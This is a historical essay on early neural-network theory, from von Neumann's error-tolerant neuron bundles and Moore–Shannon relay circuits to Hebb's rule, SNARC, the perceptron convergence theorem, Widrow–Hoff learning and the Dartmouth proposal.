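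The multiplication rule holds only if the inputs fire independently. According to the note, the most important exception occurs when physiological factors synchronise neurons. Within these limits, a researcher could design a network by logic, predict its response to a stimulus of a given strength, and change the network if measurements did not match the prediction. The theory now used frequencies, as Rashevsky's group did, but its neurons still worked without error.

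In their 1947 theory of how the cortex recognises shapes, McCulloch and Pitts wanted networks that would keep working despite small changes in excitation, thresholds and connections. Cowan writes in *Neuronal Nets*, a survey of this work, that they were perhaps the first to raise the problem. In *The Statistical Organization of Nervous Activity* (1948), they studied the reflex that contracts a stretched muscle. Each cell either fired or did not, but the response averaged over many impulses was a smooth S-shaped curve. McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann, who was then working on his own computer, took the 1947 warning about faults seriously.

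### How errors build up

In January 1952 von Neumann gave five lectures on the subject at the California Institute of Technology. They appeared in 1956 in the same volume as Kleene's paper on regular events. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) assumed that each neuron gives the wrong output with probability ε at every step, whatever the other neurons do. He took ε to be less than 1/2, because a neuron that is wrong more than half the time can be treated as computing the opposite function with an error probability below 1/2.

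His first example was the loop that stores a fact by firing for ever. If ρ is the probability that the loop is in the right state, its probability one step later is

(1 − ε)ρ + ε(1 − ρ)

The first term covers a correct state that the neuron preserves, and the second covers a wrong state that a mistake corrects. At each step, the distance of ρ from 1/2 is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.01, a loop that starts correctly is still right with probability 0.91 after 10 steps, 0.68 after 50 and 0.57 after 100. At the synaptic delay that McCulloch and Pitts assumed, 100 steps take little more than a twentieth of a second. The loop soon retains almost no information about what happened at the start, which von Neumann considered worse than an occasional wrong answer.

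Any design whose answer comes out on a single line also has a limit on its reliability. One last neuron produces the answer, so the answer is wrong at least as often as that neuron fails.

### Voting in threes

Von Neumann's first remedy was to build three copies of a network and send their outputs to a majority neuron, the same neuron that computes the three-person vote.

Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η), and all three with probability η³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

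3η² − 2η³

The majority neuron can also fail. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the neuron works, or if the majority is right and the neuron fails. Adding the two cases gives the new error rate:

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Repeated voting helps only if η′ is smaller than η. The two are equal at η = 1/2, where the output is no better than a coin toss, and at the solutions of

(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0

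The lower solution is

η₀ = ½ [1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))]

The expression under the root is positive only if ε is below 1/6. Error rates that start below 1/2 then move towards η₀. If ε is 1/6 or more, they move towards 1/2 however good the original networks were. The table starts with copies that are wrong 20 per cent of the time:

| Rounds of voting | Error rate with ε = 0.01 | Error rate with ε = 0.2 |
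|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 11.2% | 26.2% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 35.4% |

With ε = 0.01 the error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent, just above that of a single neuron.

This calculation applies only where the three inputs ought to agree. The neurons that do the network's work receive different signals, and an error in any of them may spoil the result. If each input is wrong with probability η, the output may be wrong with probability as high as ε + 3η. Von Neumann therefore put a round of voting before every working step. He could prove that this construction controls errors only if ε is below 0.0073, so neurons that fail 1 per cent of the time are too unreliable for it. He noted that more voting at each step would raise this limit, but not the limit of 1/6.

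The number of neurons required was a greater obstacle. Each working step needs three copies of everything before it, so a calculation with a chain of µ steps needs about 3^µ times as many neurons. For 160 steps, which von Neumann did not consider excessive, the factor is about 2 × 10⁷⁶, more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared the difficulty to the old question of who will watch the watchman, because the neurons that count the votes are also unreliable.

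Triplication needs much less hardware if the designer applies it once to large units. In 1962 Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed it for computers under the name "triple-modular redundancy". Each of the three modules could be a single gate, an adder or a complete computer, and the analysis allowed for failures in the voting circuits.

### Bundles of lines

Von Neumann's second method, multiplexing, avoids the limit set by the last neuron. It replaces each line with a bundle of N lines, and the proportion of active lines carries the message. In his numerical example, a bundle with at least 93 per cent of its lines active meant "yes", one with at most 7 per cent active meant "no", and anything in between counted as a failure.

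N neurons replace each neuron of the original design, and each takes one line from every incoming bundle. This spreads the work but also lets errors add up. For example, suppose three bundles of five lines each enter a set of five majority neurons. If two bundles have four active lines each and the third has none, the output may have only three active lines. The output is then only 60 per cent right, although two of the incoming bundles were 80 per cent right.

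A second set of neurons therefore has to restore the signal, much as amplifiers do in an electrical circuit. It splits every line of the bundle into three, shuffles the copies, and sends them in threes to majority neurons. If a proportion α of the lines is wrong, about 3α² − 2α³ will be wrong afterwards, not counting new failures, so an error rate of 10 per cent falls to 2.8 per cent. Without the shuffling, all three copies of a wrong line could reach the same majority neuron, which would then pass on the error.

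For his detailed estimates, von Neumann used neurons that fire unless both their inputs fire, because every Boolean function can be built from this one. He found that ε has to be below 0.0107, however large the bundles are. With ε = 0.005, the chance that a bundle fails in one operation falls rapidly as N grows:

| Lines in a bundle | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
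| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ |

Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, recalculated the table and got probabilities up to about five times higher. The increase hardly matters in practice, since adding fewer than a thousand lines would offset it.

Von Neumann then considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every 5 microseconds. To average eight hours between errors, it would need bundles of 14,000 lines. The method uses three neurons per line, so the 2,500 tubes would become about 105 million. He concluded that multiplexing was impractical with the technology of the time.

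He thought the numbers less unreasonable for a brain. He assumed 10¹³ basic units, counting parts of cells as well as whole ones, each active ten times a second, with one serious error in 10,000 years. This required bundles of 28,000 lines. If the 10¹³ units already included the duplicates, 23,000 lines were enough. Allowing a serious error every six months reduced the number only to 19,000. Shannon concluded that something like multiplexing was at least a possible basis for the brain's reliability.

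Von Neumann was more doubtful, although nerves are bundles of fibres and he thought some groups of nerve cells might restore signals. Nerve fibres seemed to convey quantities through the frequency of their impulses, and the brain appeared to use far fewer successive steps than a computer would for problems of similar complexity. He also had no proof that a fixed rearrangement of the lines would shuffle them well enough. In a network with loops, a mistake could return to the neuron that made it and perpetuate itself. According to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, he was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

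In 1948 von Neumann predicted theories "much less rigidly of an all-or-none nature" than formal logic, with more mathematical analysis and less counting of combinations. *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic in computer science*, a blog post that quotes the prediction, raises the question of why random failures should make a complicated discrete system any easier to analyse. Multiplexing partly answers this question, because the proportion of active lines in a bundle of thousands varies almost continuously and follows a normal distribution. A few equations can therefore replace an enormous list of cases.

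### Circuits of poor relays

Relays allowed a much stronger result. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, proved that enough relays, properly connected, can form a circuit as reliable as anyone likes, however unreliable each relay is.

*Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) describes their model, in which a network of relays that all receive the same signal replaces a single relay. Each contact is closed with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *h(p)* is the probability that the network conducts. For a good relay, *p* is close to 1 when the contact should be closed and close to 0 when it should be open.

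Two contacts in parallel guard against only one kind of failure. If each contact is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the pair fails to close only 1 per cent of the time, but it fails to open 19 per cent of the time. For two contacts in series, these figures are reversed. Four contacts can reduce both kinds of failure.

Take two pairs of contacts, with the contacts of each pair in series, and connect the pairs in parallel. One pair conducts with probability p² and fails to conduct with probability 1 − p². Neither pair conducts with probability (1 − p²)², so

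h(p) = 1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴

When the circuit should be closed, p = 0.9 and h = 0.9639, so it is wrong about 3.6 per cent of the time. When it should be open, p = 0.1 and h = 0.0199, so it is wrong about 2.0 per cent of the time. Connecting two parallel pairs in series instead gives h(p) = (2p − p²)², which swaps the two error rates.

The designer can then replace each of the four contacts with a complete copy of the circuit. *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks* (2019) credits Moore and Shannon with this technique, called composition. Each round uses four times as many contacts:

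| Contacts | Fails to close | Fails to open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 0.50% | 0.079% |
| 64 | 0.010% | 0.00013% |

This circuit improves reliability only if *p* is above 0.618 when the contact should be closed and below 0.618 when it should be open. Other circuits have different thresholds, and for a bridge of five contacts the threshold is 0.5. If each contact is wrong 40 per cent of the time in both positions, the bridge is wrong 34 per cent of the time, and further rounds of composition bring the error rate as close to zero as desired. A contact is useless only if it conducts equally often in both positions.

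Von Neumann's restoring stage for neurons that fire unless both inputs fire has the same formula, 2α² − α⁴, where α is the proportion of active lines. His neurons performed worse because each could add a new error while restoring the signal. In a relay circuit, the wiring combines the contacts, and the model assumes that wires never fail. The output depends only on whether current has a path through the contacts, so no unreliable final component is needed to combine their results.

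The advantage of relays is therefore partly due to Moore and Shannon's model ignoring shared causes of failure. A broken wire or a failed power supply could disable many contacts at once, and dust in the air could affect all of them. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Reliability and inspection of control systems* still treats contact circuits and circuits of logical elements as separate classes. *On hammock networks* (Cowell, Daus and colleagues, 2017) recommended small versions of Moore and Shannon's networks for arrays of very small transistors.

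### When thresholds drift

Von Neumann used to ask McCulloch how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. Alcohol would affect many neurons in the same way at once, whereas voting corrects errors best when they are independent. McCulloch's *The Stability of Biological Systems* (1957) described networks that still compute the same function when all their thresholds shift in the same direction, even though each neuron then computes a different one.

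Three neurons are enough for an example. The left neuron has two excitatory synapses from A and one from B, and the right neuron has one from A and two from B. Both have a threshold of 3, so each fires only if A and B both fire. Each has one inhibitory synapse on the output neuron, which subtracts 1 from that neuron's total instead of acting as a veto. The output neuron has a threshold of 0, so it fires unless something inhibits it.

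If all three thresholds fall by 1, A alone can fire the left neuron and B alone can fire the right one. The output neuron now tolerates one inhibitory impulse but not two:

| Inputs firing | Left, right before | Output before | Left, right after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| A | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

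The circuit computes "not both A and B" in either condition, because the change in the output neuron cancels the changes in the other two. The model neurons of 1943 could not do this because they never fired without excitation. McCulloch noted in *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise* that, by the time of von Neumann's paper, physiologists had found spontaneously active nerve cells in most parts of the mammalian nervous system.

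McCulloch argued that such circuits exist for every logical function because many combinations of neurons compute the same function. There are 16 functions of two inputs, so three neurons can combine in 16³ = 4,096 ways, but the result is always one of the same 16 functions. He estimated that about one in sixteen circuits of three randomly chosen neurons would be stable in this way.

He also dealt with thresholds that vary separately. In these circuits, neurons on the left could make mistakes only when A fired alone, and those on the right only when B fired alone. If the four input combinations are equally common and a neuron responds wrongly to one of them a tenth of the time, the neuron is wrong 2.5 per cent of the time overall. A suitable circuit of three neurons is wrong 0.25 per cent of the time, and one of five neurons 0.025 per cent. Cowan points out that the method depends on errors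 following this pattern and does not cover truly random ones.

To handle random errors, McCulloch, Cowan and Leo Verbeek returned to bundles and showed that 20 neurons could be as reliable as von Neumann's 1,000 if each received 20 inputs instead of two or three. In 1963 Shmuel Winograd and Cowan reduced the number of neurons further by letting one group compute several functions at once, using error-correcting codes like those in Shannon's theory of communication. Both results assume that a neuron with many inputs fails no more often than one with few, which is doubtful for a nerve cell or an electronic part.

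### Design by statistics

In McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 theory, one wrong connection could change the formula a network computed. Shannon observed in 1958 that computers were just as fragile, since a single error in wiring or programming usually turned the output into gibberish, while a brain could keep working after extensive damage. Von Neumann's method fixed the overall plan of a network but left the order of the lines within each bundle to chance. Designers could now ask how often a network gave the right answer and how many spare parts it needed. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, later also preferred probability theory to symbolic logic.

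Redundancy of this kind still has trouble with permanent faults. If most of the inputs to a majority neuron are always unreliable, they can outvote a reliable minority at every step. Cowan describes a solution that the engineer W. H. Pierce published in 1965, which gives more weight to more reliable inputs. An input that is wrong with probability *p* has the weight log((1 − p)/p). With natural logarithms, this is 4.6 for an input that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, 2.2 for one that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and 0 for one that is wrong half the time. One input of the first kind can therefore outvote two of the second. Nobody has to know the error rates in advance, because the circuit can set the weights by counting how often each input agrees with the output.

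## From fixed circuits to networks that learn, 1948–1962

Pierce's circuit set its own weights by counting successes. McCulloch and Pitts had designed every connection in their 1943 networks by hand, and the connections never changed. Between 1948 and 1962 several people described, built or simulated networks that improved with experience.

### Turing's unorganised machines

Turing wrote the report *Intelligent Machinery* in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory, where he had been designing a computer. It was not published until the late 1960s. It described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units with random connections. Each unit had two inputs. Its output was 0 if both inputs had been 1 a step earlier, and 1 otherwise. Von Neumann later used the same unit for his bundles of lines. No single McCulloch–Pitts neuron can replace this unit, because the unit outputs 1 when both inputs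 are 0.

Turing's worked example had only five units and did not learn. To make learning possible, he put a small switching circuit on each connection, with extra inputs for a trainer. In one setting the circuit passed signals on. In another it always sent out a 1, which effectively cut the connection because the receiving unit's output then depended only on its other input. By choosing which connections to cut, a trainer could turn a random network into a useful one. Turing stated that a large enough network could become a universal machine with limited storage. But he gave no rule for finding the right settings from the network's mistakes.

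He did give such a rule for another design, a Turing machine whose table of instructions had gaps. When the machine reached a gap, it chose an action at random and recorded it provisionally. A "pleasure" signal made the provisional entries permanent, and a "pain" signal erased them. Turing trained such a machine on paper to act as a universal machine, but he was disappointed that the training did not much resemble teaching a child.

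Turing's report does not mention McCulloch and Pitts. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, think it very likely that Turing knew McCulloch and Pitts's work by the time he began his own on networks in 1947, but they leave open whether it influenced him.

### Hebb's rule

The most influential learning rule came from psychology. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes it better at doing so. He put this in words, but later writers usually express it as

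change in *w* = *r* × *x* × *y*

Here *w* is the strength of the connection and *r* is a small constant. *x* is 1 if the sending cell fires and 0 if it does not, and *y* is defined the same way for the receiving cell. With *r* = 0.1, five joint firings raise the strength by 0.5. Hebb's synapse therefore changes gradually, whereas the one imagined in McCulloch and Pitts's Theorem VII changed completely after one joint firing.

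Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, notes that people cite the "Hebb synapse" most often, but suggests that the cell assembly may be Hebb's most important contribution. A cell assembly is a group of cells that have often fired together and so excite one another strongly. Activity can circulate in it for a while after the stimulus that set it off has gone. Hebb thus explained brief memories by circulating impulses and lasting ones by changes in synapses. He called a series of assemblies, each helping to set off the next, a "phase sequence", and offered it as an account of a train of thought.

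The rule has two weaknesses as a design for a machine. It only strengthens connections, and it does so whether or not the result was good.

### SNARC and Theseus

In 1951, Marvin Minsky, a graduate student in mathematics, and Dean Edmonds, a physics student, built a learning machine with about 40 artificial synapses. They called it SNARC, for Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator. Its task was to imitate a rat learning a maze, and lamps showed the imaginary rat's position.

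Each synapse passed an incoming signal with a probability set by the position of a knob. If a signal got through, a capacitor briefly held a charge. When the rat did something right, the operator pressed a button, and a motor turned the knobs of all the synapses whose capacitors were still charged. This made the choices that had led to the reward more likely. Minsky recalled that the rat at first moved at random and gradually came to prefer the rewarded routes. Some accounts give the machine 3,000 vacuum tubes and others 300. The lower figure is more plausible, since about six tubes for each of 40 units would make 240. Minsky and Edmonds left no learning curves to compare with those of later machines.

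Shannon's maze-solver, which he showed at the Macy conference in 1951, used relays and no model neurons. The maze had 25 squares and movable partitions. In the version that became famous, a magnet under the floor pulled a toy mouse called Theseus. The mouse tried the possible directions in turn until it reached the goal. Two relays for each square stored the direction in which the mouse had last left that square, since two relays have four combined states, one for each direction.

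These 50 relays were enough to remember a route without any detours. If the mouse went to square B when it last left square A, its last departure from B must have come later. Each step along the stored directions therefore leads to a square with a later last departure, so the mouse cannot go in a circle and must end at the goal. Moving a partition could make the stored directions wrong, and the mouse then returned to exploring and replaced them.

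Theseus learned a maze perfectly after one success, but only because Shannon had built the method of solving mazes into its circuits. Its relays stored facts about one maze. SNARC had much less built in and learned more slowly, by changing the probabilities of its connections.

### Farley and Clark's random networks

Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated learning networks on a digital computer. They published their first results in 1954 and two further experiments in the *Proceedings of the 1955 Western Joint Computer Conference*. Each network had 16 elements, eight for input and eight for output, and each element had a 75 per cent chance of being connected to any other. An element fired when its excitation exceeded its threshold. After firing, it could not fire again for a short time, and its threshold then fell gradually back to normal. Each connection had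 a weight from 0 to 15.

The task was to tell apart two input patterns, 11110000 and 00001111. Farley and Clark divided the output elements into two groups and measured the difference between the number of elements firing in each. One pattern was supposed to push this difference up and the other to push it down. At every step, the program checked whether the difference had moved in the right direction. If it had, the program added 1 to every weight that had just helped to fire an element. If not, it subtracted 1 from those weights.

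The program did not check which elements had caused the change, so it often adjusted some weights the wrong way. But over many steps, the helpful changes outweighed the others. Random noise kept the activity from getting stuck in short repeating cycles. Training took about five minutes for a typical network, and a few networks never learned because their random connections were unsuitable.

In the first 1955 experiment, Farley and Clark flipped each input digit at random, with a probability of up to 0.25. Most of the half-dozen or so networks still learned, though one or two failed. In the second, they trained networks on the two fixed patterns, stopped the learning, and presented all 256 possible patterns. They expected a network to classify a new pattern by which half contained more 1s. Single networks did this only roughly, so Farley and Clark took a majority vote of three. The vote put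 about 130 patterns in one class or the other. Roughly 90 of these had more 1s in the expected half, and fewer than ten had more in the wrong half. Most of the rest had the same number in each half.

The networks had therefore generalised in a simple way. Farley and Clark suggested this could explain how a rat trained to distinguish solid vertical and horizontal bars also distinguishes vertical and horizontal rows of dots, since most of the dots fall where the bar used to be. But they did not think the rat used the same mechanism.

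Pitts commented on the paper at the conference. He argued that chromosomes could not specify the wiring of ten billion nerve cells in detail, so before learning, only a cell's type and approximate place fixed its connections. Pitts, who had co-written the 1943 paper, was by now thinking about the brain in statistical terms, and he wanted Farley and Clark to replace their equally likely connections with more realistic probabilities. Ultrafine electrodes could now record from single cells, and he hoped researchers would test such models one part of the brain at a time.

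### A test of Hebb's theory on IBM computers

Nathaniel Rochester and his colleagues at IBM wanted to know whether cell assemblies would form. Their first simulation, on an IBM 701, had 69 neurons and followed Hebb's original theory, in which cells only excite one another. No assemblies appeared. In such a network, stronger connections spread activity to more cells, which strengthens still more connections, and nothing keeps one group of cells separate from another.

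Milner (1957), a colleague of Hebb's at McGill University, added inhibition to the cell assembly because the few properties of neurons that Hebb had allowed himself had soon proved inadequate. The IBM group knew of this revision before he published it, and they simulated 512 neurons on the larger IBM 704 with both excitatory and inhibitory connections. Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956) reported in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain* that assemblies now formed in an initially unorganised network, and that some of them grew or broke up. The assemblies still did not behave quite as the theory required. Inhibition, which McCulloch and Pitts had needed to compute exclusive-or, turned out to be necessary for learning here as well.

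### The linear threshold unit

The learning rules of the late 1950s are easiest to state for a linear threshold unit. It has inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and a threshold θ, and it fires if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

The weights and the threshold can be any real numbers, including negative ones. The unit differs from the neuron of McCulloch and Pitts in several ways:

| | 1943 neuron | Linear threshold unit |
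|---|---|---|
| Weights | numbers of synapses, so positive whole numbers | any real numbers |
| Inhibition | one active input is a veto | a negative weight, which excitation can outweigh |
| Threshold | always positive | any real number |
| Learning | none | a rule may change weights and threshold |
| Functions of two inputs that one unit can compute | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

A linear threshold unit can compute NOT by itself. With a weight of −1 and a threshold of 0, it fires when its input is 0 but not when its input is 1. It can also reproduce the behavior of any 1943 neuron by using large negative weights in place of the vetoes.

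Real-valued weights matter for learning because a small change in a weight usually changes the sum only slightly, so a rule can improve a unit gradually. In a network of logical formulas, there is no intermediate step between an AND and the OR that replaces it.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, began work on perceptrons in 1957. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a version that starts with a "retina" of sensory points, each either on or off. Random connections, some excitatory and some inhibitory, lead from these points to association units, which fire if the sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. The association units connect to response units, which give the answer.

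Only the association units' effect on the responses changed with experience. Rosenblatt called the strength of this effect the unit's value and compared several rules for changing it. In the simplest, an active unit gained value and kept it. In another, active units gained value at the expense of inactive ones connected to the same response. If 20 of 100 units are active and each gains 1, each of the other 80 loses 0.25, so the total stays the same. This avoids the endless growth that Hebb's rule allows.

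Rosenblatt calculated that the perceptron could memorise some random, unrelated patterns, but that its accuracy would fall towards chance as their number grew. If each response goes with a class of similar patterns, such as squares or circles in different positions, the perceptron can also recognise members it has never seen. He predicted that one with several thousand association units would make negligible errors on squares and circles. He reported that simulations of related systems on an IBM 704 agreed with the main predictions. Removing some association units should make every memory slightly worse without destroying any particular one, much as psychologists had found in animals with brain damage.

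He also thought perceptrons had limits. They could learn to name the colour of an object on the left, but they generally could not answer questions about relations, such as which object was to the left of the square. He thought answering such questions would require a system more advanced in principle.

The laboratory also built a machine, the Mark I, with 400 photocells, 512 association units and eight response units. Motors turned potentiometers to change the weights.

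### Learning OR from zero

The rule now known as the perceptron rule changes weights only after a mistake:

- If the unit should have fired but did not, add 1 to the weight of every active input and lower the threshold by 1.
- If the unit fired but should not have, subtract 1 from the weight of every active input and raise the threshold by 1.
- If the answer was right, change nothing.

Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn OR, starting with both weights and the threshold at 0. A trainer shows it the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 in turn, again and again. It makes five mistakes:

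| Mistake | Input | Unit's answer | Right answer | New w₁ | New w₂ | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 00 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit now fires if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which is OR, so it makes no more mistakes. Correcting one answer can spoil another. For example, the second correction lowered the threshold again and brought back the first mistake.

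### The convergence theorem

*Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1962) gave a central place to the convergence theorem. If some choice of weights and threshold gives the right answer for every example in a finite set, and every example keeps reappearing, the rule will find such a choice after a finite number of corrections.

A short proof, like the one the mathematician Albert Novikoff published in 1962, also shows that the number of corrections is limited. The weights and the threshold form a single vector **v**. Each example becomes a vector **z**, which is its list of inputs with −1 appended, and with all the signs reversed if the unit should stay silent. The unit is right whenever **v**·**z** is positive, and each correction adds **z** to **v**.

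Now let **u** be a solution of length 1, with **u**·**z** at least γ for every example, where γ is greater than 0. Each correction increases **v**·**u** by at least γ. It also increases the squared length of **v**, but by no more than R², where R is the length of the longest example, because **v**·**z** was zero or negative when the unit made its mistake. After *k* corrections from zero,

kγ ≤ **v**·**u** ≤ length of **v** ≤ R√k

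and so k ≤ R²/γ². The vector **v** has to grow steadily in the direction of the solution, while its total length can grow only as the square root of the number of mistakes.

For OR, the longest example is (1, 1, −1), so R² = 3. The solution with both weights equal to 2/3 and a threshold of 1/3 gives γ = 1/3. The limit is therefore 27 corrections, and the unit needed five.

The theorem covers only examples in the training set, so it does not guarantee that the unit will classify new ones correctly. It also applies only to a single layer of changeable weights. In Rosenblatt's basic perceptron, the connections from the retina to the association units were fixed. Rosenblatt also considered how to train these connections, in a chapter of his 1962 book that includes a section on "back-propagating error correction procedures".

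### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

For some tasks no solution exists. To compute exclusive-or, a linear threshold unit would have to satisfy four inequalities:

1. Inputs 00, silent: 0 < θ
2. Inputs 10, firing: w₁ ≥ θ
3. Inputs 01, firing: w₂ ≥ θ
4. Inputs 11, silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth. No choice of weights works, so the perceptron rule would never stop making corrections.

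On a graph, the four possible input pairs are the corners of a square. A linear threshold unit can compute a function only if a straight line separates the pairs that make it fire from the rest. Exclusive-or fires at two opposite corners, and no straight line separates those from the other two. The same is true of its negation, "X and Y agree", so a single unit can compute only 14 of the 16 functions of two inputs.

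Three McCulloch-Pitts neurons can compute exclusive-or, and so can a perceptron with a suitable association unit. If that unit fires only when both inputs are active, the response unit can use a threshold of 1 and give each input a weight of 1 and the association unit a weight of −2. The limit therefore applies to a single unit connected directly to the inputs. Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on perceptrons later made it famous.

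### Widrow and Hoff's rule

At Stanford in 1960, the engineer Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff published another way to train a threshold unit. They called their paper *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, so the language of Shannon's field had now met adjustable weights. Instead of asking whether the unit had fired correctly, they measured how far the weighted sum, *s*, was from a target, *d*, of +1 or −1. Each weight then changed by

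*r*(d − s)x

With *r* = 0.1, a target of 1 and a sum of 0.4, the weight of an input equal to 1 rises by 0.06. If the threshold were 0, the perceptron rule would leave the weight unchanged, because the unit has already given the right answer.

Widrow and Hoff's rule, repeated many times with small steps, brings the average squared error close to its minimum. It therefore settles on a reasonable compromise even when no perfect solution exists. But the smallest squared error does not always mean the fewest wrong answers, so the rule can miss a perfect solution that the perceptron rule would find.

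### Rosenblatt's case against symbolic logic

Rosenblatt used threshold units, but he did not think logic was the right language for describing a brain. In 1958 he wrote that symbolic logic and switching theory had produced many brain models that were merely "logical contrivances for performing particular algorithms". His examples included McCulloch and Pitts, Kleene and Minsky. He also listed Rashevsky, mistakenly, since Rashevsky's group had used differential equations, not logic.

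Rosenblatt's practical objection was that a logical formula describes a network whose connections are all known, but anatomists knew the brain's connections only in general outline. Probability theory could describe the average behaviour of a class of networks with the same general plan. He credited Ashby and von Neumann with raising the right question, namely how imperfect networks with many random connections could work reliably, but said that Boolean algebra was poorly suited to answering it.

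Rosenblatt also thought the logical models were wrong about the brain because they required overly precise connections and timing, used too many neurons, and could not explain how one part of the cortex could take over from another. Their supporters expected later refinements to remove these faults, but he thought removing them would take "a difference in principle".

His first argument is strong when applied to networks that learn, because a designer cannot write down in advance the formula each neuron will end up computing. But it is weaker than it seems against McCulloch and Pitts, who had attached probabilities to their formulas in 1943, studied averages over many nerve cells in 1948, and never claimed that a fixed network was a factual account of learning. By 1955 Pitts was himself recommending random connections.

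Rosenblatt was more generous in 1962. He called his model neuron "a direct descendant" of McCulloch and Pitts's, and said his general approach owed most to Hebb, to Karl Lashley's experiments on memory in brain-damaged animals, and to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had written a book on perception. He also insisted that a perceptron was first of all a model of the brain, not an invention for artificial intelligence, and complained about newspaper stories of a Navy robot that could think.

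### The Dartmouth proposal and *Automata Studies*

The name "artificial intelligence" came from a proposal dated 31 August 1955 for a summer study at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy, a mathematician there, wrote it with Minsky, Rochester and Shannon. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to work for two months in 1956 on the idea that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence that someone described precisely enough.

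The third of the proposal's seven topics was "neuron nets", or how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they would form concepts. The proposal named Pitts and McCulloch among those who had worked on this problem, along with Rashevsky's group, Farley and Clark, Minsky, and Rochester and Holland. Networks were therefore part of artificial intelligence from the start, listed alongside language, abstraction and creativity.

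Shannon was by far the best known of the four, and McCarthy and Minsky had both worked for him at Bell Labs in the early 1950s. For his own research at Dartmouth, he proposed to apply information theory to computers and brain models. He mentioned reliable computing with unreliable parts, which he and Moore had studied for relays. He also wanted to match a simple model brain to a simple environment, then make both more complex in stages. His proposal did not include his switching algebra.

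Shannon and McCarthy were already editing *Automata Studies*, which came out in 1956. McCarthy later said that he was disappointed by how few of the contributions dealt with intelligence, and that this was one reason he wanted a bolder name for the Dartmouth project. The book had sections on finite automata, Turing machines and the synthesis of automata. It included papers by Kleene on regular events, von Neumann on unreliable neurons, Minsky on the basic parts from which finite automata can be made, and Albert Uttley on machines that learned conditional probabilities. Rosenblatt cited five of its chapters in 1958. He counted Kleene, Minsky and James Culbertson among the logical modellers whose approach he wanted to move away from, but drew on Uttley and von Neumann for his own.

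### Did both kinds of AI descend from the 1943 paper?

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and historian of cognitive science, traces both main branches of AI to McCulloch and Pitts. In her account, symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit statements according to rules, took up the logic of their 1943 paper, while network AI took up the neurons. Abraham notes that later writers have treated the work as fundamental to both branches. Olshausen and Hillar claim in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI* that digital computers and neural networks share an origin in the paper.

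What people wrote at the time gives a more mixed picture:

| Work | What it did with McCulloch and Pitts |
|---|---|
| Turing, 1948 | did not mention them |
| Hebb, 1949 | named them with Rashevsky's group, whose models he thought had so far simplified the psychology too much |
| Farley and Clark, 1955 | cited Hebb and Lashley, but not them |
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | listed them among those who had worked on how neurons could form concepts |
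| Rosenblatt, 1958 | cited them as logical modellers whose approach he rejected |
| Rosenblatt, 1962 | named them as the source of his model neuron |

Researchers may have read the paper without citing it. Pitts discussed Farley and Clark's work in public, and they almost certainly knew his. Minsky remembered that reading Rashevsky and McCulloch and Pitts as a student had led him towards SNARC. On learning, however, the people who built these networks referred mainly to psychologists. Hebb's rule did not draw on propositional logic, and Widrow developed his rule from engineers' work on filters that adjust themselves to a signal.

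Network research also grew out of the mathematical biophysics of Rashevsky's group. Rosenblatt discarded logic and computation, which Piccinini regards as the new elements in the 1943 paper. He kept the all-or-none unit with a threshold and added negative and adjustable weights.

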